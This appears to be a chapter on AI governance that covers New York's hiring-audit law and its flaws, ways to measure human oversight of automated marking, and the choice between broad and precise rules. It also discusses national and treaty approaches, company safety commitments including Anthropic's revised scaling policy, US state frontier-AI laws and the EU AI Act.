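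Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median works well for an employer that interviews the top half of its applicants, but few employers interview that many. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women. The women's impact ratio for interviews, which is the one that matters to the applicants, is then 0.25.

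Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144* before the city had settled the rule. In one of their constructed cases, everyone in one group scores near 50, while the other group is split between people who score near 20 and people who score near 80. Both groups have the same median, so the city's measure shows no difference. Yet almost everyone rejected by a low cut-off, or selected by a high one, would come from the split group.

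Filippi and colleagues also tested the city's measure on real data from a recruitment company, covering 77,460 people. The company had trained ten models to score applicants from 0 to 100, with 50 as the cut-off. The researchers checked each model once by sex and once by ethnicity, comparing the ratio at the median, which the city's measure uses, with the ratio at the cut-off. In four of the 20 checks, one ratio was below 0.8 for some group and the other was not. In three of those four, the city's measure missed a disparity that appeared at the cut-off. For people of two or more races, one model's ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

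The two measures disagreed only four times in 20, and one of the three misses was a difference between 0.800 and 0.786. However, the cut-off of 50 is close to the middle of the scale, where the two measures should agree best. An employer that takes only the top few per cent would probably see larger gaps.

Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells audits under this law, so they have an interest in how the city defines an audit. They propose averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, or calculating the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. They concede that it is better to use the employer's cut-off if it is known. A drafter could require auditors to use that cut-off. Auditors would need to ask each employer for one number, and the published ratio would describe what happened to that employer's applicants.

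### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

Finding the audits took the researchers hundreds of hours over more than a year, because the city kept no public register. They searched employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job advertisements, then auditors' websites, and compared their list with those of other researchers. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since employers largely decide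 for themselves whether it covers their tools.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen groups, some of them tiny, so one low ratio is quite likely. Among individual sets of results, such as the comparison by race for one tool, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. None of these sets compared people by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

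Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if, for each ratio, everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question and none of them had advanced. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

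The 70% figure shows that most of the published ratios above 0.8 don't rule out a disparity, not that 70% of the ratios broke the four-fifths rule. It describes an extreme case that the researchers consider unlikely, and the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Employers could easily narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate of applicants who didn't disclose their group, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

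An audit must use records of real applicants unless there are too few for a "statistically significant" result, in which case it may use *test data*. The city has not defined statistical significance and requires only an explanation of where test data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results would have been much the same for any hiring tool. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

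Several employers that use the same tool can pool their records and share one audit. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but there is no minimum, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a small firm advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.4. It joins a pool in which the other employers advanced half of their 4,900 men and half of their 4,900 women. The ratio for the whole pool is 0.99, and the small firm can post that figure on its website.

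Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found identical results in audits posted by different companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all used tools from the vendor HireVue, and their audits seemed to include some of the same analyses. The rules allow this, but someone who applied to JetBlue can't learn from such an audit how JetBlue treated its applicants.

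The city's formula for the impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because the way one auditor combined its data made a different group the point of comparison. The city had published worked tables to prevent this confusion. Drafters should assume that people will read a formula in several ways, and should test it with a few auditors before making it binding.

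### When the number replaces the value

Hiring can be unfair even when selection rates are equal. An employer that chose interviewees by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group, but would treat the best applicants no better than the worst. A tool could also select the strongest men and a random set of women at the same rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept that the city had a practical reason for choosing the impact ratio, since it needs no information about who was qualified. This makes the ratio a sensible way to flag possible unfairness, but the audit has no second step to examine qualifications.

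The ratio also covers only the hiring stage where the tool is used. If the city set a pass mark of 0.8, an employer could meet it by inviting ten more women to a first interview and then hiring the same people as before. The audit also does not have to compare applicants by age, disability or pregnancy, so a tool could reject every applicant over 55 without changing any of the required figures.

Two of the audited tools, both from HackerRank, show how a measure can fail when applied to a different kind of system. They flag possible cheating, and one of them detects plagiarism, so applicants don't want to be selected. If such a tool flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, the first group has an impact ratio of 1 and the second has 0.5. A lower ratio is usually read as a sign of disadvantage, so the second group would seem to be disadvantaged even though the tool flags the first twice as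 often. Gerchick and colleagues had to leave these tools out of their analysis. A school that used the hiring formula to check its own plagiarism software would also misidentify the disadvantaged group.

People also mistook a duty to publish figures for a duty to be fair. When enforcement began in July 2023, news reports said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law does not require. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. An audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including tools for which most applicants' data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which it had failed a tool.

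An applicant who believes the city has certified a tool is less likely to question a rejection, so a weak audit could leave the applicant worse off than no audit. A legislature that wants only disclosure can reduce this risk by calling the document a "statement of selection rates" and banning the word "passed" from it.

If the legislature wants to impose a duty of fairness, it has to fill in the two blank rows of the table. One version would require an employer to suspend a tool if, at the employer's own cut-off, the ratio for any group of at least 100 applicants is below 0.8 over a year, unless the employer can show that the tool measures something the job needs. The legislature would also have to specify what happens when too much data is missing, or employers would have a reason to stop asking applicants about race and sex. The auditor should also see the employer's own records. Since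 auditors largely rely on what the employer gives them, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of the audited systems in depth.

### What would count as evidence of human oversight?

Many sets of principles call for human oversight as well as fairness between groups. Oversight means that a person understands what a system is doing and can correct it. It is much less clear what to count when checking for oversight than when checking for fairness.

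New York's Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's test for that phrase, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. Under the second condition, a tool whose score counts for 40% of a decision is covered if two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if its score counts for 30% and the others for 35% each.

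Someone can check these weights on paper, but the weights may have little to do with how people decide. A busy recruiter may look at the score, agree with it, and fill in the other two boxes to match. Testing the software wouldn't reveal this. Cen and Alur recommend that auditors at least be able to feed a system inputs and observe its outputs, but they point out that such tests can't show whether an organisation follows good practice. Human oversight depends on the people who work with the tool, so the evidence for it has to come from watching what they do.

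Suppose the school's board wants teachers to oversee the marks that the marking system gives. The requirement is meant to protect pupils from wrong marks that no teacher notices, and the head of English is responsible for meeting it. Choosing how to measure oversight is difficult because the obvious candidates are all weak.

A signature on each batch of marks shows only that a teacher signed. A log of how often teachers change a mark is more informative, but if they change 4 marks in 200, the system may be very accurate, or the teachers may be clicking "accept" without reading. The time spent on each essay can expose the worst cases, since nobody reads 800 words in eight seconds, but a teacher who knows about the timer can leave the essay open without reading it.

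A better test is to plant errors. Each term, the head of English takes 200 marked essays and changes 20 of the marks by 15 points. Teachers review all 200 as usual, without knowing which marks were changed, and the head corrects any planted errors they miss before pupils see the marks. The board might require teachers to catch at least 16 of the 20. It also needs to limit how many of the other 180 marks they change by a similar amount, because a teacher who changed every mark would catch all the planted errors. If the teachers miss the target, the school could give them fewer essays to review at a time, or stop using the system until they have had training.

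This measures whether teachers pay attention, which is only part of oversight. A teacher may notice a wrong mark but leave it alone because changing it means filling in a long form or arguing with the head of department. The board would have to check for that separately, by counting how many of the teachers' corrections were later reversed and by asking teachers in private whether they had ever let a mark stand that they thought was wrong.

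## Deciding how binding the rule should be

Planting wrong marks would show the school's board whether teachers read the marks they approve, but the board still has to decide whether to require the head of English to run this test or only advise it. A ministry that wants the test in every school has more options, from a page of advice to a statute. The more binding options generally take longer to write and correct.

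### Six instruments

| Instrument | Speed | Reach | Legitimacy | Cost of change | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | Weeks or months | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Depends on who wrote it | Low | None directly |
| Voluntary commitment | Weeks or months | Companies that sign | Weak, because signatories agree to their own duties | Low | Bad publicity |
| Technical standard | Usually years | Those who adopt it, or whose customers insist on it | Expert agreement, often among companies | Moderate | Loss of a certificate or a sale |
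| Contract | Weeks or months | The parties only | Both parties consent, but pupils have no say | Both parties must agree | Damages or cancellation |
| Statute | Usually years | Everyone within its scope | Strong, because an elected legislature passes it | High | Fines and court orders |
| Treaty | Years, and then ratification | States that ratify it | Strong if parliaments approve it | Very high | Mostly left to national law |

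These are only tendencies, and some sanctions are stronger than they look. A court may treat official guidance as evidence of what a careful school would have done. In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise to its customers can face legal action for deceiving them.

A ministry that buys software for 3,000 schools can bind a vendor by contract within months, without a vote in parliament. But the contract doesn't cover the free chatbot that pupils use at home, because its maker hasn't signed it. The ministry needs a statute to bind that company.

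### When a precise rule is worth writing

How binding to make a rule is a separate choice from how precise to make it. For example, a statute can demand "reasonable care", while non-binding advice can recommend re-marking exactly 100 essays.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of precise rules and broad ones, which he called "standards" (not to be confused with technical standards). The legislature works out most of what a precise rule requires once, in advance, whereas everyone who has to obey a broad rule must work out what it requires in their own situation, and a court must do so again if there is a dispute. Precise rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply, so they cost less overall when the same kind of case comes up often.

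Suppose a ministry wants schools to check their marking systems for unfair errors. It can write "take reasonable care that marks are fair" for $10,000, and each school then pays an adviser $600 to explain it. Or it can write the precise re-marking rule, which costs $60,000 because the ministry has to run a trial to choose the sample size and the limit. Each school then spends $100 working out what to do.

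| Schools | Broad rule | Precise rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $22,000 | $62,000 |
| 100 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 1,000 | $610,000 | $160,000 |

The precise rule costs $50,000 more at the start and saves $500 per school, so it breaks even at 100 schools. If new technology makes the rule obsolete after 80 schools have used it, the ministry does not recover the full cost of the trial.

The example leaves out the effect on behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A school that can't spare $600 for an adviser will guess what the law requires or do nothing.

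Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from when it gets its content, so precise rules need not be crude, despite their reputation. The ministry could set different limits for essays and maths papers in advance, and a court deciding what was "reasonable" could look at a single fact and ignore the rest.

### Why broad rules depend on trust

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known champion of broad rules. Its eleven binding "Principles for Business" included requirements that firms act with integrity and treat customers fairly. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms selling people unsuitable products. It also argued that broad rules would outlast changes in the market, that senior managers could understand them, and that they would give firms less reason to obey the letter of a rule while defeating its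 purpose.

Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) accepts that broad rules can do all this but finds that they can also do the opposite, sometimes within the same system. Firms are free to innovate but may become timid because they can't tell what the regulator will accept. The regulator may become timid too, especially when tough enforcement has little political support. Broad rules can build trust between regulators and firms, but in Black's view they don't work unless some trust already exists. This is a serious problem for AI because regulators and companies often have little shared history.

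Black also gives good reasons to distrust the label "principles-based". The FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, British accounting regulators avoided much of the political fallout partly by calling their approach principles-based, although the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical.

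Black favours combining broad rules to catch evasion with detailed ones where people need certainty. The school's policy could require teachers to check marks properly and set the planted-error test as a minimum. A head of English who planted only absurd errors, such as zero for an excellent essay, would pass the test but break the broader rule.

### Why, when and how to regulate

Chesterman gives several reasons for regulating AI. Buyers know less about a product than its maker does, and some harms fall on people who never bought it. A law may also protect a right even when breaching that right would be efficient, as with bans on discrimination. But a rule may slow innovation or impose costs for little benefit.

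The usual argument for acting early is the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for doing nothing. Chesterman thinks people apply it too widely. Nobody knows the exact failure rate of self-driving cars, but everyone understands what a crash is, so a regulator can weigh that harm against the record of human drivers. Chesterman thinks the principle properly applies to only one of the usual AI examples, the possibility of a general AI turning on its makers. Unfair marks are like car crashes, since a school can measure them.

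The opposite approach is "masterly inactivity", a nineteenth-century term for watchful restraint. Chesterman says it can give a government time to develop a strategy, but is not itself a strategy. A government taking this approach still talks to companies, funds research and encourages technical standards. If it does nothing, judges will make the rules from whichever cases reach them, and only after somebody has been harmed.

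Chesterman separates three kinds of problem that call for different regulation. Liability and insurance can manage most commercial risks, sometimes after a supervised trial with real customers. A few uses, such as letting a machine decide to kill, should be banned. And public bodies should not hand certain decisions to a machine, however accurate it is, because the legitimacy of those decisions depends on someone answering for them. On this view, a public exam result would still need a named person responsible for it even if the software improved.

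Under New Zealand's 2020 Algorithm Charter, which two dozen government agencies signed, commitments go from optional to mandatory as harm to people's wellbeing becomes more likely or more severe. A school board could similarly write one policy that advises teachers on using AI to plan lessons and sets binding rules for using it to mark students' work.

### Four national choices

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. These regulators know their sectors, but some uses of AI fall outside all of their remits. For example, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, oversees public qualifications but not a school's internal marking.

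Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance for AI in general. It published its *Model AI Governance Framework* in 2019 and has since added guidance on generative AI and AI agents. But it does legislate for specific problems. Chesterman mentions, for example, that in 2017 it made interfering with trials of self-driving vehicles an offence.

Japan's 2025 law set up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the businesses involved, but it imposes no penalties.

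South Korea went further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and both promotes the industry and imposes duties. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, which include those that assess school pupils. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would issue fines, so in late 2026 the duties are binding but companies face little immediate risk of a fine.

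A country without an AI statute can have stronger sanctions than a country with one. The largest fine under South Korea's AI act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The UK can fine a vendor that misuses pupils' data up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under a data protection law that has few provisions on AI. A ministry comparing countries should therefore look at all the laws that apply to a system.

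### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding. By signing, a government shows only that it intends to join, and it takes on the duties when it ratifies. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour of joining, with 74 abstentions. The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

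The treaty was still not in force in late October. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the UK, the United States and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says the treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

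Some published accounts get the treaty's status wrong. An update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date and lists the UK, France and Norway as having ratified it. The database shows no ratification by any of them.

Once the treaty is in force, members will still be able to choose whether to apply its duties to companies or take other suitable measures. Norway has chosen to apply the duties, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will apply the duties through its own AI Act, so ratification probably adds little to what companies there already have to do.

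### How well companies kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, for instance, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where a company's own documents showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%.

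Some scores are too generous. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because those that make no such products got full marks. Others may be too harsh. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero can mean that a company kept quiet about something it did. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where there are good reasons for some secrecy. The average there was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its breakdown by company works out at 17%.)

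The vague wording of the commitments also made them hard to score. The two researchers who scored them initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's business and include an exact definition of success and a public report after, say, six months.

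A more direct method is to test what companies do. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* describes an independent check from February 2024 that included sending companies test reports of security flaws to see whether their systems for handling such reports worked. Google scored 20 out of 20, Anthropic 13 and IBM 5.

None of this shows how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. A company that already tested its models in 2022 gets the same credit as one that started because of the commitments it made to the White House. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

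### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its policy on dangerous model capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

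The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company added that governments had moved slowly and that it might not be able to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone.

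Anthropic had partly foreseen this. In 2023 it expected that one company might be unable to meet the later requirements, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. The promise still had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the promise led it to build stronger protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, which it activated in May 2025. Outsiders can see that the protections exist, but the claim that the promise led to them is the company's own.

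Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, given the protections Anthropic built. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic's promise did not last until then.

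In its place, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and reports on risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It will follow some stricter safeguards if it is confident its competitors are doing the same. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. No regulator or court had to approve any of these changes. Voluntary commitments are hard to rely on because companies can revise them this easily.

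### Laws that make companies write the rules

Three US states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks like those Anthropic and others first wrote voluntarily, though only California's law is in force so far. Each law specifies the topics a framework must cover, but the company decides most of what it promises to do.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the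 start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

This hybrid suits a field where the companies know more than legislators about which tests work. It also stops a company from ignoring a promise in its framework without legal risk. The weakness is that a careful company takes on more of that risk than a vague one. If a developer promises to run five named tests before every release and skips one, the state can easily prove the breach, but it is hard to say what would breach another developer's promise to "consider appropriate testing".

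Companies can also keep their legally required commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic meets these legal requirements mainly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Anyone who wants to know what a state can enforce has to read the compliance framework. Illinois's audits should help show whether companies follow their frameworks, but an auditor who only checks a company's conduct against a weak framework will find little wrong.

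### A voluntary scheme that works like a licence

The US government's scheme is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it says that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the government is, in practice, licensing models.

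Chesterman cites a similar, older proposal by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu suggested that regulators of fast-changing industries make informal "threats", asking companies to comply and holding formal rules in reserve. This is quick, and regulators can easily change their minds. But companies need to know what would satisfy the government in order to plan, and the public can't judge the scheme without seeing its terms. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Under a licensing statute, the government would normally have to publish its criteria and give companies a way to appeal.

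### Waiting or legislating early

People who want legislators to wait can point out that those who act early often target the wrong harm. Chesterman recalls a British Royal Commission of 1906 that studied the risks of the motor car and thought the main one was dust. Anthropic's thresholds addressed a plausible harm, but within three years they had still proved hard to apply. If a legislature had copied them into a statute in 2023, it would have had to amend the statute or enforce it without anyone knowing where the thresholds lay. A strict law may also send work abroad. After the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, its researchers fell behind those in other countries.

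Waiting to legislate has its own drawbacks, because schools keep buying systems and vendors keep building products around whatever the law allows. Legislators who lack the information to set a threshold can get it from an early law that requires companies to report incidents, as California's does.

Supporters of early law can also cite Anthropic's decision. The company said it could not bind itself while its competitors remained unbound, and a statute covering all of them would remove that reason. But no single country's statute covers them all. An American law ordering developers to pause would not stop a developer in China, and no treaty in force would either.

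This is a good objection to a national pause but a poor one to rules about marking or hiring. A vendor that sells to French schools has to obey French law wherever it is based, and so do its competitors in that market.

Wang and colleagues note that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both so new that there is little evidence on which works better, so the choice has to rest mostly on the kind of harm. A ministry has little to gain by waiting to regulate marking systems. Teachers can already measure unfair marks, and the same case comes up in thousands of schools, so a precise and binding rule should be worth the effort of writing it. For the most dangerous abilities of new models, a broad duty with compulsory reporting is a better first law, because even the companies' own tests can't yet reliably show when a model has reached a dangerous level.

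## Writing a statute: from the EU's ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over five years after the expert group published its voluntary guidelines. The main drafts from the years between are public, so anyone can trace which of the group's seven requirements became law, which were weakened, and who changed them.

### The guidelines and the self-assessment list

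The expert group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. It has a lot of advice on ethics and robustness, but leaves what is lawful to existing law.

The assessment list, which the group revised in July 2020, was more practical because it turned the seven requirements into questions a company could ask about its own system. But nobody had to use it. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that organisations could add or ignore questions, and that no certification scheme existed to show that a company had followed the list. A vendor of marking software could skip every question about bias and still truthfully say it had used the list.

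### From seven requirements to a list of risky uses

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document, had the most influence on the later law. The expert group had addressed all AI, but the White Paper proposed new binding rules mainly for high-risk uses. It observed that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

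The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed possible duties on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. It omitted societal and environmental well-being, which never returned as a general duty.

Under the White Paper, a system would usually have been high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. The paper's examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, so a school's marking system might not have qualified. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 replaced this test with a list of specific uses, including marking.

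The proposal took its method of enforcement from EU product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the legal requirements, and then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Many of the concerns that the law addresses came from the expert group, but this method of enforcement is much older than AI ethics.

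### What the bargaining changed

The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and both institutions formally approved it the following spring. The table compares the four texts on six disputed points.

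| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live face recognition by police in public | Ban with exceptions | Ban with exceptions | Full ban | Ban with exceptions |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for companies too | Ban for companies too | Ban for companies too |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education |
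| General-purpose AI | No specific duties | Duties, with details left to the Commission | Direct duties on developers | Direct duties, with more for the most powerful models |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | No duty on deployers | No duty on deployers | Duty on nearly all deployers of high-risk systems | Duty on public bodies and some private ones |
| General ethical principles | No binding article | No binding article | "Best efforts" duty for everyone | Mention in the preamble |

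Parliament got most of what it asked for, but in a narrower form. Governments wanted to keep live face recognition for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks, and the Act lets police use it for these purposes under strict conditions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about a week before the Council settled its position. The Council had already been working on general-purpose AI, but ChatGPT's success made the subject far more contentious. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that company codes of conduct should govern the underlying models. The Act instead puts binding duties on developers, although companies can use codes of practice to show that they comply.

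The last row is the most relevant to the move from ethics to law. Parliament wanted an article requiring everyone who develops or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow principles drawn from the expert group's list. The rule would have been very broad, and a regulator would have struggled to prove that a company had not tried hard enough. The negotiators dropped the article but kept a passage in the preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, which recalls the seven items the group had called requirements and describes them as "non-binding ethical principles".

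Another passage, the European Commission's *Recital 7*, says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Preambles help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. Together, the two passages are good evidence that the legislators had the guidelines in mind but did not want to enforce them as written.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest is "unacceptable", and the guide counts nine prohibited practices at this level:

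1. manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
2. exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in harmful ways
3. social scoring
4. predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits
5. collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases
6. recognising emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons
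7. using biometric data, such as a face, to infer characteristics such as race or religion
8. identifying people remotely in public in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions
9. generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth began to apply on 2 December 2026. Article 5 of the Act splits the ninth ban into two points, so it lists ten points in total.

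Even an obvious prohibition needs detailed wording, as the ninth ban shows. Almost any capable image generator could produce an intimate picture of a real person, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover ordinary products. The legislators therefore banned the sale of systems made to produce such images and of systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such images. The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person, not cartoons, and exempts images to which the person has explicitly consented.

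High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of eight areas, including employment, education, policing, and credit and other essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check. A provider can decide that a system used in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

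Transparency duties apply to limited-risk systems. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The fourth level, minimal risk, covers most AI, such as spam filters, and adds no specific duties. General-purpose models have their own chapter outside the four levels because they have no single use to classify. The same model can write poems and letters rejecting job applicants.

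### Where the seven requirements ended up

The table matches each item on the expert group's list to the main articles that cover it. It follows the AI Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| 2019 requirement | Main articles | What the Omnibus changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design for oversight) | Nothing in the article |
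| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Nothing in either article |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality of data), 4a (sensitive data for finding bias) | Moved the rules on sensitive data from 10 to the new 4a and extended them |
| Transparency | 13 (information for deployers), 50 (disclosure to the public) | Revised the procedure for codes of practice under 50 |
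| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias), 27 (assessment of effects on rights) | Let deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment under 27 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 (voluntary codes) | Extended a provision on small firms to mid-sized ones |
| Accountability | 17 (provider's quality management), 26 (deployer's duties) | Adjusted 17 for smaller firms |

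Six of the seven requirements have at least one binding article, but apart from Articles 4a, 50 and 95, everything in the middle column applies only to high-risk systems. For most other AI, most of the seven remain voluntary, as they were in 2019.

The match is also loose. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against it, but it sets no limit on how much a system's errors may differ between groups. A provider could thoroughly document the training data for a marking system and still leave a 5-point gap between pupils who speak English at home and those who do not.

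Privacy is still mostly covered by the EU's data protection law, which the Act leaves in place. Only a few of the Act's binding rules address well-being. Providers of general-purpose models must document energy use, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that serious harm to the environment counts as a "serious incident". An organisation that wants to limit the environmental impact of its AI will usually have to set those limits in its own policy or contracts.

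The new Article 4a eases the conflict between checking for bias and protecting privacy. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, for these checks in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Organisations that use it must show that other data would not be adequate, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A school that meets these conditions could check whether its marking system is unfair to pupils with dyslexia. The extension permits such checks but does not require them.

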